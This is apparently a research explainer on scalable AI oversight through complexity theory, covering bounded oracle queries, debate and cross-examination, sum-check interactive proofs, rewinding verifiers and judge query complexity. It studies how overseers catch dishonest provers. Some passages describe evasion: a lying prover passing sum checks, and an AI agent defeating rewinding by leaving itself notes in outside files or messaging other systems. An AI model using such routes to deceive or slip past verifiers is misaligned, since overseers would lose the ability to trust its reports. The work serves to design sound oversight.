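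Ai and Tao proved that adding one adaptive question after polynomially many parallel ones never lets an overseer settle more problems. Buss and Hay had already proved the more general result that any fixed number of parallel rounds is equivalent to a single round.

### Two adaptive questions are equivalent to three parallel ones

The census needs one extra question after the count. Beigel (1991) found a way to avoid that question, and so showed that k adaptive questions to an NP oracle can solve exactly the same yes-or-no problems as 2ᵏ − 1 parallel ones.

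Suppose an overseer has three questions about a computer program:

- A: Does some setting make it fast enough?
- B: Does some input make it crash?
- C: Does some set of restrictions make it pass every test?

The overseer approves the program if A is "yes" and B is "no", or if C is "yes".

Suppose the overseer starts by assuming all three answers are "no", then receives the available proofs one at a time. With no proofs, the overseer rejects the program. If proofs of A, B and C arrive in that order, the overseer approves the program, then rejects it, then approves it again, changing its mind three times. If the proof of C arrives first, the overseer changes its mind only once. The table shows the largest number of changes that any order could cause.

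| Questions with the answer "yes" | Most changes of mind | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None, or only B | 0 | reject |
| Only A, only C, A and C, or B and C | 1 | approve |
| A and B | 2 | reject |
| A, B and C | 3 | approve |

The correct verdict is "approve" whenever the largest possible number of verdict changes is odd. Once the proofs have arrived in an order that produces that many changes, the remaining proofs can't change the verdict again, so it must already be the verdict that takes every proof into account.

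The overseer asks, "Could proofs arrive in an order that changes my mind at least twice?" An NP oracle can answer this, since the proofs and their order together prove a "yes". If the answer is "yes", the overseer next asks about at least three changes, and otherwise about at least one. Two questions therefore replace three. *On Computing Boolean Connectives of Characteristic Functions* (Chang and Kadin, 1992) gives the general proof, which searches over 2ᵏ possible numbers of changes with k questions.

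The saving applies only if the overseer needs a single yes-or-no verdict. Three yes-or-no answers can form eight combinations, but two questions can distinguish only four. If an overseer could always find all three answers with two adaptive questions, P would equal NP.

Chang and Squire (2001), in *Bounded Query Functions with Limited Output Bits*, studied the case in between, where the overseer needs two bits of information that depend on three parallel questions. They proved that if two adaptive questions were always enough to find those bits, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse, meaning that all its levels above a certain point would be the same. Most theorists think this is unlikely, so two questions are probably not always enough, even though two bits have only four possible values.

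### Why this fails for human judgement

If the oracle is a person, an overseer can still replace adaptive questions with parallel ones, but can't replace parallel questions with fewer adaptive ones. Suppose an overseer needs to know whether an odd number of three job references are convincing. After two judgements, the third could still change the answer, so the overseer needs all three. An overseer using a census would first ask whether at least two references are convincing. A person can answer that only by judging the references one by one, so it takes more than one judgement.

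Chang and Kadin found that the saving requires an oracle whose questions can be combined. For any two questions, the same oracle must be able to answer a third whose answer is "yes" exactly when both answers are "yes", and a fourth whose answer is "yes" exactly when at least one is. The overseer must also be able to find these combined questions quickly. This is easy with an NP oracle. For example, "Does some input crash program 1?" and "Does some input crash program 2?" combine into "Is there a pair of inputs where the first crashes program 1 and the second crashes program 2?" Individual human judgements are not guaranteed to combine this way.

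Any summary of someone's judgements can also help only so much. Amir, Beigel and Gasarch proved in *Some Connections between Bounded Query Classes and Non-Uniform Complexity* that if an overseer can always learn k answers from one oracle by asking fewer than k questions of some other oracle, then circuits of polynomial size can reproduce the first oracle's answers. If human judgement is too complicated for such circuits to imitate, no system can report k judgements in fewer than k yes-or-no answers. Debate therefore has to reduce the number of human judgements needed in another way, by having models argue about what the person would say.

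Other oracles can reduce the number of questions much further than an NP oracle can. A parity oracle reports whether the number of valid proofs for a claim is odd. *The Complexity of Choosing Parity Projections* (2026) explains how to combine any polynomial number of adaptive questions to such an oracle into one. For each possible list of predicted answers, the overseer sets up a combined count that is odd exactly when every prediction is correct and the answers would lead the overseer to approve. Only one list is correct, so the total of these counts is odd exactly when the overseer should approve.

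### Which answers does each question depend on?

Many sets of questions fall between fully parallel and fully adaptive. We can draw such a set as a network, with an arrow from each question to any question that depends on its answer. Gottlob (1995) proved in *NP Trees and Carnap's Modal Logic* that the shape of this network determines how many questions the overseer needs to ask an NP oracle.

If the network is a tree, so that only one route connects any two questions, logarithmically many adaptive questions are enough. If the network can have any structure without circular dependencies, it can express exactly the problems in Pᴺᴾ. If circular dependencies are allowed, the class rises to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

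These trees show which questions depend on which answers, unlike delegation trees, which show which overseers consult each other.

A chain counts as a tree if each question depends only on the answer just before it. In a chain of 1,000 such questions, every question after the first has only two versions, one for each possible previous answer. The overseer could ask all 1,999 versions at once, then use each answer to pick the version of the next question that applies. Beigel's result shows that 11 adaptive questions can replace the 1,999 parallel ones.

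If each question in a chain depends on all the earlier answers, there is an arrow from each question to every later one, so the chain is not a tree. When the hospital grants leave by seniority, the question about the 30th nurse depends on 29 earlier answers and has about 537 million versions, one for each combination of yes-or-no answers. Gharibian and Rudolph show that chains like this can express every problem in Pᴺᴾ, because an overseer can word each new question using all the answers so far.

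Even in a tree, one question may depend on so many others that it has too many versions to list. Gottlob therefore also used a points system. Each question is worth more points than the combined total for all the questions that depend on it, directly or indirectly. The score for a set of proofs is the sum of the points for every question it proves.

Leaving out an available proof loses more points than any change to the later questions could gain, so the highest-scoring set gives the correct answer to every question. The overseer finds the highest score by binary search, which takes about as many questions as the logarithm of the total points. If a model supplied the proofs and received its score as a reward, it would earn the most by answering everything correctly.

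If a question depends on 30 independent ones, the overseer can give each of the 30 two points and the final question one point. The points total 61, so there are 62 possible scores, and the overseer can find the highest achievable one with six questions. If that score is odd, the final answer is "yes".

For the seniority problem, the points have to double at each step up the list. They total 2³⁰ − 1, so the search takes 30 questions and saves none. Gottlob's proof rearranges trees to keep their total points polynomial, but no one knows how to do this for every network.

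### Splitting up a network

Gharibian and Rudolph extended the theorem to networks that are not trees but are easy to split up. A network's separator number s is the smallest number such that removing at most s questions can always split the network, or any part of it, into pieces that each contain no more than about half of the remaining questions. The separator number is 1 for a tree and n − 1 for a network in which all n questions are connected to each other.

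Gharibian and Rudolph proved that an overseer can settle a network of n questions by asking roughly s log n adaptive questions, in time n to a power proportional to s. If s is fixed, the overseer needs only polynomial time and logarithmically many questions, so the problem is in Pᴺᴾ[log].

For example, if each question in a chain of 1,000 depends on the previous five answers, removing five questions in a row cuts the chain in two. The bound is then about 50 questions, ignoring constant factors. If s is close to n, the time becomes exponential and the theorem gives no advantage.

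In an example network of seven questions, the answer to question 1 affects questions 2 and 3, whose answers both affect question 4. In the same way, question 4 affects 5 and 6, which both affect 7. There are two routes from 1 to 4, so the network is not a tree. The network's separator number is 2.

Questions 1 and 4 each start a section, and the later questions in a section depend only on the answer to its first question. The overseer can therefore prepare two versions of each later question, one for each possible answer.

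| Question | Versions | Still depends on | Points per version | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | nothing | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 each, for the two answers to 1 | nothing | 2 | 8 |
| 4 | 2, for the two answers to 1 | matching versions of 2 and 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 and 6 | 2 each, for the two answers to 4 | nothing | 2 | 8 |
| 7 | 2, for the two answers to 4 | matching versions of 5 and 6 | 1 | 2 |

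The total is 21 points, so there are 22 possible scores. The overseer can find the highest score that a proof gets with five questions. It then uses one more to ask whether proofs with that score lead to a "yes" on question 7 when the overseer follows the correct versions from question 1.

That is six questions, only one fewer than asking the original seven in order. But if the network continues the same pattern for 333 sections, it contains 1,000 questions and the total rises to only 3,331 points, so the overseer needs 13 questions instead of 1,000.

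This network is unusually simple because the same kind of split works everywhere. The general method splits the network about log n times and prepares a version of each question for every combination of answers to the removed questions. Each split removes up to s questions, so one question may have around 2^(s log n) versions, and the method is slow when s is large.

Shallow networks are easier to oversee. If the longest path has d arrows, the overseer needs about d log n questions and only polynomial time, even if the network is hard to split.

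### Does every extra question help?

Each extra question probably lets an overseer settle new problems. Kadin proved in 1988 that if k + 1 questions to an NP oracle were no better than k, for even one fixed k, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. Gharibian and Rudolph note that if two questions were no better than one, then one would be as good as logarithmically many.

This does not show whether polynomially many adaptive questions are better than logarithmically many. Theorists believe they are, but Buss and Hay showed why it is hard to prove. They gave every computer, including the NP oracle, access to the same additional oracle. Pᴺᴾ and Pᴺᴾ[log] are equal with one choice of additional oracle and different with another, though in both cases each extra question helps as long as the number of questions is fixed. So a proof that would still work with any additional oracle can't settle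 whether the two classes are equal.

*Near-Maximum Circuit Lower Bounds for Exponential Time with Merlin-Arthur Queries* (Ren and Williams, 2026) proves that when an overseer asks many questions in few rounds, the number of "yes" answers in each round is enough to determine the result of the computation. The first total determines which answers in the first round are "yes", and therefore which questions come next. The second total does the same for the second round, and so on.

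The totals from r rounds of up to t questions each take up about r log t bits. Twenty rounds of a million questions each produce 20 million answers, but the totals fit into 400 bits.

Ren and Williams used this to study functions that need nearly the largest possible circuits. Most functions from n bits to one bit need about 2ⁿ/n gates, but finding a specific one that does is hard. They proved that an algorithm can compute such a function in exponential time, given one bit of advice for each input length and an oracle that checks proofs using random choices. The proof relies on an older procedure that makes many queries to an NP oracle in few rounds, so its list of totals is short enough to work out one bit at a time.

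An overseer could find the totals in the same way. In the example with 20 million answers, this would take about 400 questions, but the overseer would have to wait for about 400 rounds of answers instead of 20.

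## How does debate reach PSPACE by following a single path?

An overseer who questions an NP oracle gets a proof with every "yes" but has to trust every "no". Debate addresses this by adding a second strong system that is rewarded for exposing the first one's errors. If both systems play optimally, a judge who reads one exchange of polynomial length can settle any problem in PSPACE. A tree needs exponentially many overseers to settle the same problems.

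### A formula is a game

The formula "there is an a such that for every b, a equals b" is false when a and b can each be true or false. With a tree, we find this out by comparing four pairs of values. In a debate, one model, Alice, argues that the formula is true and another, Bob, argues that it is false. Alice chooses a, because she needs one value that works. Bob then chooses b, because he needs one counterexample. Whichever value Alice picks, Bob picks the other, the judge sees that they differ, and Bob wins.

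If we change the formula to "for every b there is an a such that a equals b", Bob must choose first, so Alice can copy him and always win. The judge makes only one comparison in either debate.

Irving and colleagues proved that debate reaches PSPACE by extending this game to longer formulas. The judge can rewrite any problem in PSPACE as a formula that alternates between "there is" and "for every". Alice chooses each value that follows "there is", Bob chooses each value that follows "for every", and the judge checks whether the rest of the formula holds for those values. The side that is right wins under optimal play, because Alice can always keep a true formula true, whatever Bob does, and Bob can always keep a false one false.

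The transcript of a debate is one path through the tree of all possible choices. With forty variables, there are about 1.1 trillion such paths. A delegation tree covers them all at once and a long chain works through them one by one, but the judge of a debate sees only one path of forty values.

That path is good evidence only if both players are strong. In the first debate, Bob could blunder by copying Alice, and the judge would wrongly conclude that the formula was true. When both players are strong, the judge can learn from the result, just as an amateur can guess which of two Go professionals is better by counting the final score of one game. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* notes that debate reaches only NP if we drop the assumption of optimal play and count only the answers that the judge could verify.

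Developers need the debates only for training. Once the models play optimally, a false opening answer always loses, so users can accept the opening answer without running the debate.

If each side must state its claim before the argument begins, the honest side has fewer arguments to answer. Irving and colleagues also tested how much this matters. Two programs saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing six of its pixels, one at a time, to a judge. The judge was a classifier that recognised 59.4% of digits from six random pixels. One program argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The honest program won 88.9% of games when the liar had to name its digit at the start, but only 74.4% when the liar could settle on any wrong digit during the game.

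Debate can't go beyond PSPACE if the whole exchange has polynomial length, because one computer can search the possible debates one path at a time, as it can with a polynomially deep tree.

### Debates with a fixed number of statements

Shorter debates reach smaller classes. Irving and colleagues matched each length to a familiar way of training models.

| Statements | What the judge can settle | Class | Similar training method |
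|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Is this true? | P | learning from correct answers |
| 1 | Is there an x that I would accept? | NP | reinforcement learning |
| 2 | Is there an x that I would accept whatever the reply? | level 2 of the polynomial hierarchy | two-round games |
| n, fixed | n alternating choices | level n of the polynomial hierarchy | n-round games |
| polynomially many | any number of choices up to a polynomial | PSPACE | games of variable length |

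Every extra statement should help, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

### Finding one error in a count

Debate also works on problems that don't look like games. Suppose Alice claims that there are 32 prime numbers from 0 to 127. There are 31, and she mistakenly included 91, which is 7 × 13. Bob asks her to split her count between the two halves of the range, and disputes the half whose count is wrong.

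| Range | Alice's count | Her counts for the halves | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–127 | 32 | 18 and 14 | 64–127 |
| 64–127 | 14 | 7 and 7 | 64–95 |
| 64–95 | 7 | 4 and 3 | 80–95 |
| 80–95 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 88–95 |
| 88–95 | 2 | 2 and 0 | 88–91 |
| 88–91 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 90–91 |
| 90–91 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 91 |

The judge checks that each pair of counts adds up to its total, then tests whether 91 is prime. If Alice's total is wrong and the two counts add up to it, at least one of them must be wrong too.

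A short debate can do more than a short chain because Bob knows where to look. A short chain with no opponent could also follow one half at each step, but its overseers wouldn't know which half contained the error. If they chose at random, they would reach 91 one time in 128. For a single error among all the numbers of up to forty bits, the chance would be about one in 1.1 trillion.

The same method can check a long computation. Alice states what the computer's memory contains at the halfway point and at the end, and Bob says which half of the run is wrong. After a hundred rounds, they have narrowed a run of 2¹⁰⁰ steps down to one step, which the judge can check. The tree that halves the same run is about 10,000 levels deep, because its overseers have to search for the midpoints that Alice states in a debate.

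This works only if the computation involves no randomness. If it includes coin tosses, Alice could claim that a hundred in a row came up heads. That is extremely unlikely, but each toss could have come up heads, so Bob can't point to a wrong step.

Alice must also know the halfway state, which can take exponentially many steps to find. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduces debates that avoid both problems. The honest side needs to simulate only polynomially many steps, even if its opponent uses exponentially many, and the debates can cover systems that behave randomly.

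### One prover and a random point

An interactive proof follows a single path without an opponent. A prover who may be lying exchanges messages with a polynomial-time verifier who can make random choices. The verifier must accept true claims and reject false ones with high probability. IP is the class of problems that have such proofs. In 1990, Adi Shamir proved that IP equals PSPACE, building on work by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan.

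*The Relativized Relationship between Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems, IP and PSPACE* (Russell and Sundaram, 1993) showed that IP is exactly the class of problems debate reaches if Bob plays at random. Shamir's proof rewrites the problem so that almost any random choice exposes a lie. Without this rewriting, a random Bob would almost never find the error in a long count.

The central tool is the sum-check protocol. Suppose a prover claims to know how many assignments of a and b make "a or b" true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, we can write "a or b" as the polynomial f(a, b) = a + b − ab. It equals 1 for three of the four pairs, so the correct total is 3. The verifier does all arithmetic modulo 7, keeping only the remainder after division by 7.

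An honest prover first adds up the two values of b and sends the result as a formula in a:

g(a) = f(a, 0) + f(a, 1) = a + 1

The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 1 + 2 = 3. This leaves two sub-claims, that the total is 1 when a is 0 and 2 when a is 1. A tree would check both, and in a debate Bob would pick one. The verifier instead picks a random value of a from 0 to 6, such as 5, and asks the prover to justify only g(5) = 6.

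This one claim can replace both sub-claims because g is a straight line. If either sub-claim is false, the prover's line differs from the true one. Two different lines cross at most once, so at most one of the seven values of a would make this claim true despite the false sub-claim.

Now suppose a dishonest prover claims that the total is 4.

| Prover sends | Verifier's sum check | Correct formula | Random choice | Prover's value | Correct value |
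|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a + 1 | 1 + 3 = 4, passes | a + 1 | a = 5 | 4 | 6 |
| 4b | 0 + 4 = 4, passes | 5 + 3b | b = 3 | 5 | 0 |

The prover passes both sum checks, but the verifier can calculate f(5, 3) directly. The value is 5 + 3 − 15 = −7, which is 0 modulo 7. The prover's formula gives 5, so the verifier rejects the claim.

This prover would have escaped detection only if the verifier had picked 0 for a or 5 for b, a chance of about 27%. Escape is much less likely when the verifier picks from a larger set of numbers. MIT's *SumCheck* lecture notes (2026) prove that the chance is at most md/|F|, where m is the number of variables, d is the highest power of any variable and |F| is the size of that set. For 100 variables, with d = 1 and a 128-bit prime in place of 7, the chance is below one in 10³⁶.

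TQBF also uses "for every" and "there is". "For every" becomes the product of the polynomial's values at 0 and 1, which is 1 only if both values are 1. "There is" combines the same two values with the expression used for "or". Each of these can double the powers in the polynomial, so the proof adds steps that lower them without changing any value at 0 or 1.

Shamir's prover may need exponential time even when the original computation was fast. The MIT notes describe a later protocol by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, built entirely from sum-checks, in which the prover needs only polynomial time. Apart from reading the input, the verifier's work is roughly proportional to the circuit's depth and grows only slowly with the number of gates, so computations that run well in parallel take the least work to check.

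### What happens when judgement is an oracle?

The last step of sum-check evaluates f at a = 5 and b = 3, which are not truth values. This is easy when f is a known formula, but not when f depends on a person's judgement. A manager can judge an applicant who has a degree (1) or one who does not (0), but can't judge an applicant whose value for "has a degree" is 5. Any answers the manager made up would be very unlikely to fit the polynomial.

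A result relativises if it stays true when every party gets access to the same oracle. IP = PSPACE does not relativise. Chang, Chor and colleagues (1997) proved in *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* that, for almost all oracles, IP and PSPACE differ and some problems have no interactive proof even though their "no" answers have short proofs.

For example, suppose a prover claims that none of 2¹⁰⁰ files contains a fault, and only an oracle can recognise a fault. If one file is faulty, a dishonest prover can send the same messages that an honest prover would send if none were. A verifier who checks a trillion files at random has less than a one-in-a-quintillion chance of finding the faulty one. In a debate, Bob names the faulty file and the judge asks the oracle about it.

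The proof for debate works with any oracle because Alice and Bob still choose ordinary values, and the judge consults the oracle only about the case they end on. Russell and Sundaram confirmed that debate equals PSPACE for every oracle, as long as the PSPACE computation's oracle queries fit in its memory. Their result about random play also holds for every oracle. With almost any oracle, then, an opponent who chooses well is strictly more useful than one who chooses at random.

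With an oracle, the judge may have to read more of the debate. Without one, a judge who makes a few random choices can settle every problem in PSPACE by reading a fixed number of bits, however long the debate is. Russell and Sundaram proved that with almost any oracle, no fixed power of n is enough bits for every problem. The important question to the oracle may be too long for the judge to read within that limit.

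According to *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026), AISI's alignment team holds that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. This is a reasonable rule of thumb when people judge, because we can ask them questions but can't write their judgement as a polynomial. It is less convincing when the oracle has a known mathematical structure.

### Cross-examination and pointers

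NEXP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have a proof of exponential length that an algorithm can check in exponential time. For example, given a short rule that describes a network of 2¹⁰⁰ points, the problem might be to decide whether we can colour every point red, green or blue so that linked points always have different colours. NEXP contains EXP.

Suppose Alice falsely claims that such a colouring exists. In an ordinary debate, Bob could ask her for the colours of two linked points, but she could remember her first answer and choose a different colour for the second. In cross-examination, which Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano proposed in 2020, Bob asks separate copies of Alice, which don't see each other's answers. Her answers then amount to one fixed colouring. Since no valid colouring exists, it must give two linked points the same colour, and Bob shows the judge that pair.

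Debate with cross-examination reaches NEXP, and adding pointers extends it to RE. RE contains every problem whose "yes" answers a program can confirm if it runs for long enough. Other methods reach the same classes by turning problems into polynomials, but those methods fail for typical oracles.

| Class | Without an oracle | With any oracle |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | one prover | two competing provers |
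| NEXP | two provers who cannot talk to each other | two competing provers, with cross-examination |
| RE | two provers who cannot talk but share entangled quantum particles | two competing provers, with pointers to a record of unlimited size |

The methods in the middle column work even if every prover is dishonest, while those in the right column require the provers to compete and play optimally. The last row is mostly of theoretical interest, since no real computer has unlimited memory.

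### Checking one prover when some answers may be wrong

Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two equally able models, one of which tells the truth. They looked for ways to check a single prover even when the computation uses an oracle. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no method can do this efficiently for every computation. For example, if the result depends on whether an odd number of 1,000 references are convincing, the verifier would have to check them all.

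Chen and colleagues therefore study robust computations, whose output stays the same even if a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. The prover lists every question and answer and sends the verifier a short fingerprint of the list, so that later changes can be detected. It then proves that the computation gives the claimed result with these answers, which requires no further judgement. Finally, the verifier picks entries at random and asks the oracle those questions.

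If the claimed result is false, more than a fraction ε of the answers must be wrong. With ε = 10%, 44 random checks have a 99% chance of finding a wrong one, whether the list contains a thousand answers or a billion.

Chen and colleagues also give a version that doesn't rely on cryptography and another for oracles that follow a low-degree polynomial. The table leaves out small factors. d is the number of levels of questions that depend on earlier answers, and D is the circuit's depth.

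| Oracle or computation | Secure against | Judgements to check | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust computation | any prover | about d/ε | about d × D |
| Robust computation | polynomial-time provers | about 1/ε | a fixed number |
| Low-degree oracle | polynomial-time provers | 1 | very few |

One check is enough for a low-degree oracle because two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points, which is also why sum-check works. We can extend a database, such as a copy of the web, to a low-degree polynomial, but we can't do the same for a person.

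Chen and colleagues argue that computations based on human judgement should be robust anyway, because people make mistakes. They suggest asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This works poorly for one of their examples, a legal contract in which every passage must be right. Suppose 11 people judge each of 100 passages. Six wrong answers about the same passage, only about 0.5% of the 1,100 answers, could hide a serious flaw. The verifier would need around 840 random checks for a 99% chance of finding one of them.

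Signed answers avoid the need for robustness. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) have the oracle digitally sign each answer so that a prover can't invent one. A verifier can then check any oracle computation quickly, given standard cryptography and a signer who signs only genuine answers. But if the oracle is a person, that person must still make and sign every judgement the computation uses.

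### Rewinding the prover

When the prover is an AI model, the verifier may control the computer it runs on. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) uses this control to check robust computations without relying on cryptography or a truthful model. The verifier saves the model's state, asks a question, then restores the saved state and asks another. The restored model has no memory of the first question, so it can't adapt its second answer to it. Cross-examination prevents the same adaptation by questioning separate copies of the model.

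The prover prepares a long record of the computation, including the oracle's claimed answers, but doesn't send it. The verifier asks for one small piece at a time, each time rewinding the prover to the moment just after it prepared the record, so the replies are as consistent as if the prover had written the record down in advance. The record uses an error-correcting code, which spreads any error over many places, so the verifier needs to check only a few pieces. The verifier also checks a random sample of the claimed answers against the oracle.

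The verifier reads the circuit once, and after that its running time depends mainly on the lengths of the input and output and on 1/ε. The prover's running time is proportional to the size of the computation.

Guan and colleagues tested this with the kind of digit classifier used as the judge in the 2018 debate experiment. Each computation ran the classifier on many random six-pixel views of one image and reported whether a majority of the results supported a given digit. The researchers used 50 images and increased the number of views from 256 to about 67 million.

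The verifier typically queried the classifier 74 to 80 times at every size, with less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of accepting a false result. For the largest computations, direct computation needed 840,000 times as many queries. The verifier took 1.9 milliseconds, compared with 16 for direct computation, but it was faster only above about seven million views. The prover took about 60 times as long as direct computation. These times understate the benefit for slow judges, because the program looked up the classifier's answers in a precomputed table.

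In a separate test on an ordinary computation with no oracle, the rewinding prover was 1.8 to 2.1 times as fast as Flock, a leading cryptographic proof system.

The digit experiment measures how much work oversight takes, but gives little evidence about whether real oversight tasks are robust. Guan and colleagues chose images whose results were already stable, and changing about 30% of the answers typically left the result the same. They also point out that an overseer could have estimated a simple majority without a prover by sampling about as many views. The method is meant for computations that process the answers further or use them to choose later questions.

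Rewinding also fails if the model can store information somewhere that the verifier doesn't reset. An AI agent that can write to an outside file or message another system could leave itself notes about earlier questions. The resource estimates leave out the work of saving and restoring the model, although each restore of a large model means copying its state.

### When does "reaches PSPACE" mean the same thing?

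Irving and colleagues compared debate and amplification using two equivalent definitions of PSPACE. Debate corresponds to games of polynomial length, and amplification to recursion of polynomial depth. Both reach PSPACE in the same sense, because they settle the same problems with polynomial depth if the models are optimal.

*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* originally listed both amplification and debate at PSPACE, but Hubinger's proof for amplification used an exponentially long chain, while debate needs only polynomially many statements. The later result that amplification reaches EXP also depends on exponential depth, so it doesn't show that amplification is stronger than debate. Debates of exponential length would also reach EXP if each statement gave the full current position, by Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer's theorem on alternating machines.

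Amplification and debate also reach PSPACE without the exponential work that overseers must do with chains and trees. Both rely on a trained model, so an overseer handles only one step of the tree at a time in amplification, or judges one debate at a time.

In the table, depth means the number of statements for debate and the number of rounds of perfect training for amplification.

| Arrangement | Depth | Message size | Opponent | Overseers per question | Class |
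|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | polynomial | polynomial | no | polynomially many | P |
| Chain | exponential | polynomial | no | exponentially many | PSPACE |
| Tree | polynomial | polynomial | no | exponentially many | PSPACE |
| Tree | exponential | polynomial | no | exponentially many or more | EXP |
| Tree with pointers | polynomial | unlimited, through pointers | no | exponentially many | EXP |
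| Amplification | polynomial | polynomial | no | one per training question | PSPACE |
| Amplification | exponential | polynomial | no | one per training question | EXP |
| Debate | fixed number n | polynomial | yes | one judge | level n of the polynomial hierarchy |
| Debate | polynomial | polynomial | yes | one judge | PSPACE |
| Debate with cross-examination | polynomial | polynomial | yes, questioning separate copies | one judge | NEXP |

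## How few judgements can the human judge make?

A debate of polynomial length can settle any problem in PSPACE, but the transcript might be millions of words long. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) examines how little of it the judge has to read. The paper defines a problem's debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must read to be sure of the right answer under optimal play. Each bit read from the transcript or the original input counts as one query, and the judge can use the bits already read to choose which to read next. The count excludes the length of the transcript and the debaters' work.

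Suppose a power station has 1,048,576 (2²⁰) sensors and is safe only if all of them read "normal". Alice claims that it is unsafe and gives the 20-bit number of a sensor with an abnormal reading. The judge reads that number and then the sensor's one-bit reading, which takes 21 queries. A judge with no debaters might have to read every sensor.

### Walking down a circuit or naming one gate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give two general methods for problems with more structure than this. Both start from a circuit that computes the answer, and the judge and both debaters know the circuit.

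In one method, the debaters walk down the circuit from the output. Suppose Alice claims the output is "no" and Bob claims it is "yes". If an AND gate outputs "no", at least one input must be "no", so Alice points to one. If an OR gate outputs "yes", at least one input must be "yes", so Bob points to one. Each choice takes one bit. The walk ends at a bit of the original input, which the judge reads to see who was right. In total, the number of bits the judge reads is at most the circuit's depth plus 1.

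The other method is a form of cross-examination. Alice writes out the value of every gate, and Bob gives the number of one gate whose value doesn't follow from its two inputs. The judge reads that number, Alice's value for the gate and the values of its inputs. If the circuit has s gates, this takes log₂ s + 3 queries.

The table compares the methods on two circuits, each with 1,048,576 inputs and 1,048,575 gates. In the chain, each gate combines the previous result with one new input. In the tree, the gates combine results in pairs, as in a knockout tournament.

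| Circuit | Depth | Queries when walking down | Queries when naming a gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1,048,575 | 1,048,576 | 23 |
| Balanced tree | 20 | 21 | 23 |

On the tree, walking down takes two fewer queries than naming a gate, and the debaters write only 20 bits instead of about a million. On the chain, walking down saves the judge almost nothing, but naming a gate takes 23 queries, as it does on the tree. When the judge can name gates, the number of queries depends only on the circuit's size.

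### Disputing a chain of a million steps

Bob can also find the error by repeated halving, as in the dispute over the number of primes, without Alice first writing everything out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used this method, called bisection, in their 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate.

Suppose someone has to ask an oracle 1,000,000 questions. Each answer is unpredictable and becomes the next question, so adding people hardly speeds this up, as with the earlier chain of 1,000 questions. Alice and Bob have each followed the whole chain, and they disagree about the last answer. Alice's answers are wrong from question 700,000 onwards.

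| Halving | Alice states her answer to question | Bob | Steps still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | agrees | 500,000 |
| 2 | 750,000 | disagrees | 250,000 |
| 3 | 625,000 | agrees | 125,000 |
| 4 | 687,500 | agrees | 62,500 |
| ... | ... | ... | ... |
| 18 | 699,999 | agrees | 4 |
| 19 | 700,001 | disagrees | 2 |
| 20 | 700,000 | disagrees | 1 |

The disputed stretch always starts with an answer that Alice and Bob both accept and ends with one they dispute. After 20 halvings, it contains a single step. The judge gives the oracle the agreed answer to question 699,999 and compares the oracle's reply with Alice's answer to the next question. If Bob had been lying instead, the halvings would have led to a step that Alice got right.

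The chain took a million rounds to follow, but checking it took 20 exchanges and one question to the oracle. With cross-examination, checking takes one exchange, because Alice hands over her full record and Bob immediately names question 700,000. The judge can therefore check a sequential task without going through its steps in order. The debaters still have to go through them in order, so debate saves the judge time but doesn't produce the answer any sooner.

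Bisection can involve much more reading than cross-examination. At each halving, Alice has to state everything in the computation's memory, and the judge checks that this is a valid state. If the memory holds 10,000 bits, the judge reads 200,000 bits over 20 halvings.

### Why so little reading is enough for PSPACE

The 2026 paper's main theorem is that a judge who reads on the order of log n bits, where n is the length of the input, can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly. This class extends PSPACE by also giving the algorithm a hint of polynomial length, called advice, which must be the same for every input of a given length. The theorem needs advice because the definition lets the judge follow a different reading plan for each input length.

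Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that so few bits are enough by starting with an ordinary debate of polynomial length. Its judge works in polynomial time, so a polynomial-size circuit can do the same work. After the debate, Alice writes out the value of every gate in that circuit. Bob names a gate that she got wrong, and a new judge checks only that gate. If the original judge's circuit has a billion gates, the new judge reads 33 bits.

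Repeating the trick doesn't further reduce how much the judge must read. The new judge must be able to look up any of the billion values, so a circuit for the new judge is at least about as large as the circuit for the old one.

The converse depends on counting the places where a judge could look. A judge who reads 10 bits can look in at most 1,023 places, for the same reason that 1,023 parallel questions can replace ten adaptive ones. A judge who reads c log₂ n bits can look in fewer than nᶜ places. The debaters can leave out every round that the judge would never look at, since it can't affect the verdict. If an honest debater's later moves depend on a missing round, the debater can make up the opponent's reply and continue, because an honest strategy has to win against every reply. The judge's reading plan fits into a table of polynomial size, which serves as the advice. The result is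 an ordinary debate of polynomial length, which can only decide problems in PSPACE.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a million-bit input needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. Twenty is roughly the minimum, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that so few are enough. The number rises to 43 if the original judge's circuit has n² gates, and to 63 if it has n³ gates, which is still only about eight characters of text at one bit per query.

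### The least a judge can read

Counting places also gives a lower bound on the number of queries. If the answer can depend on any of the n input bits, the judge must be able to look at any one of them, which requires more than log₂ n queries. With 1,048,576 sensors, 20 queries reach at most 1,048,575 places, one too few. The 21 queries in the power station example are therefore the fewest possible.

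Letting the judge make random choices and be wrong up to a third of the time saves very few queries. For each input bit, there are two inputs that differ only in that bit but have different answers. Suppose Alice argues as she honestly would for one input, and Bob as he honestly would for the other. The transcript is equally plausible for both inputs, so the judge can only tell them apart by reading that bit. With fewer than log₂ n − 3 queries, the judge can reach less than an eighth of the input bits. On pairs that differ in any other bit, the judge can do no better than guess, so is wrong more than a third of the time overall.

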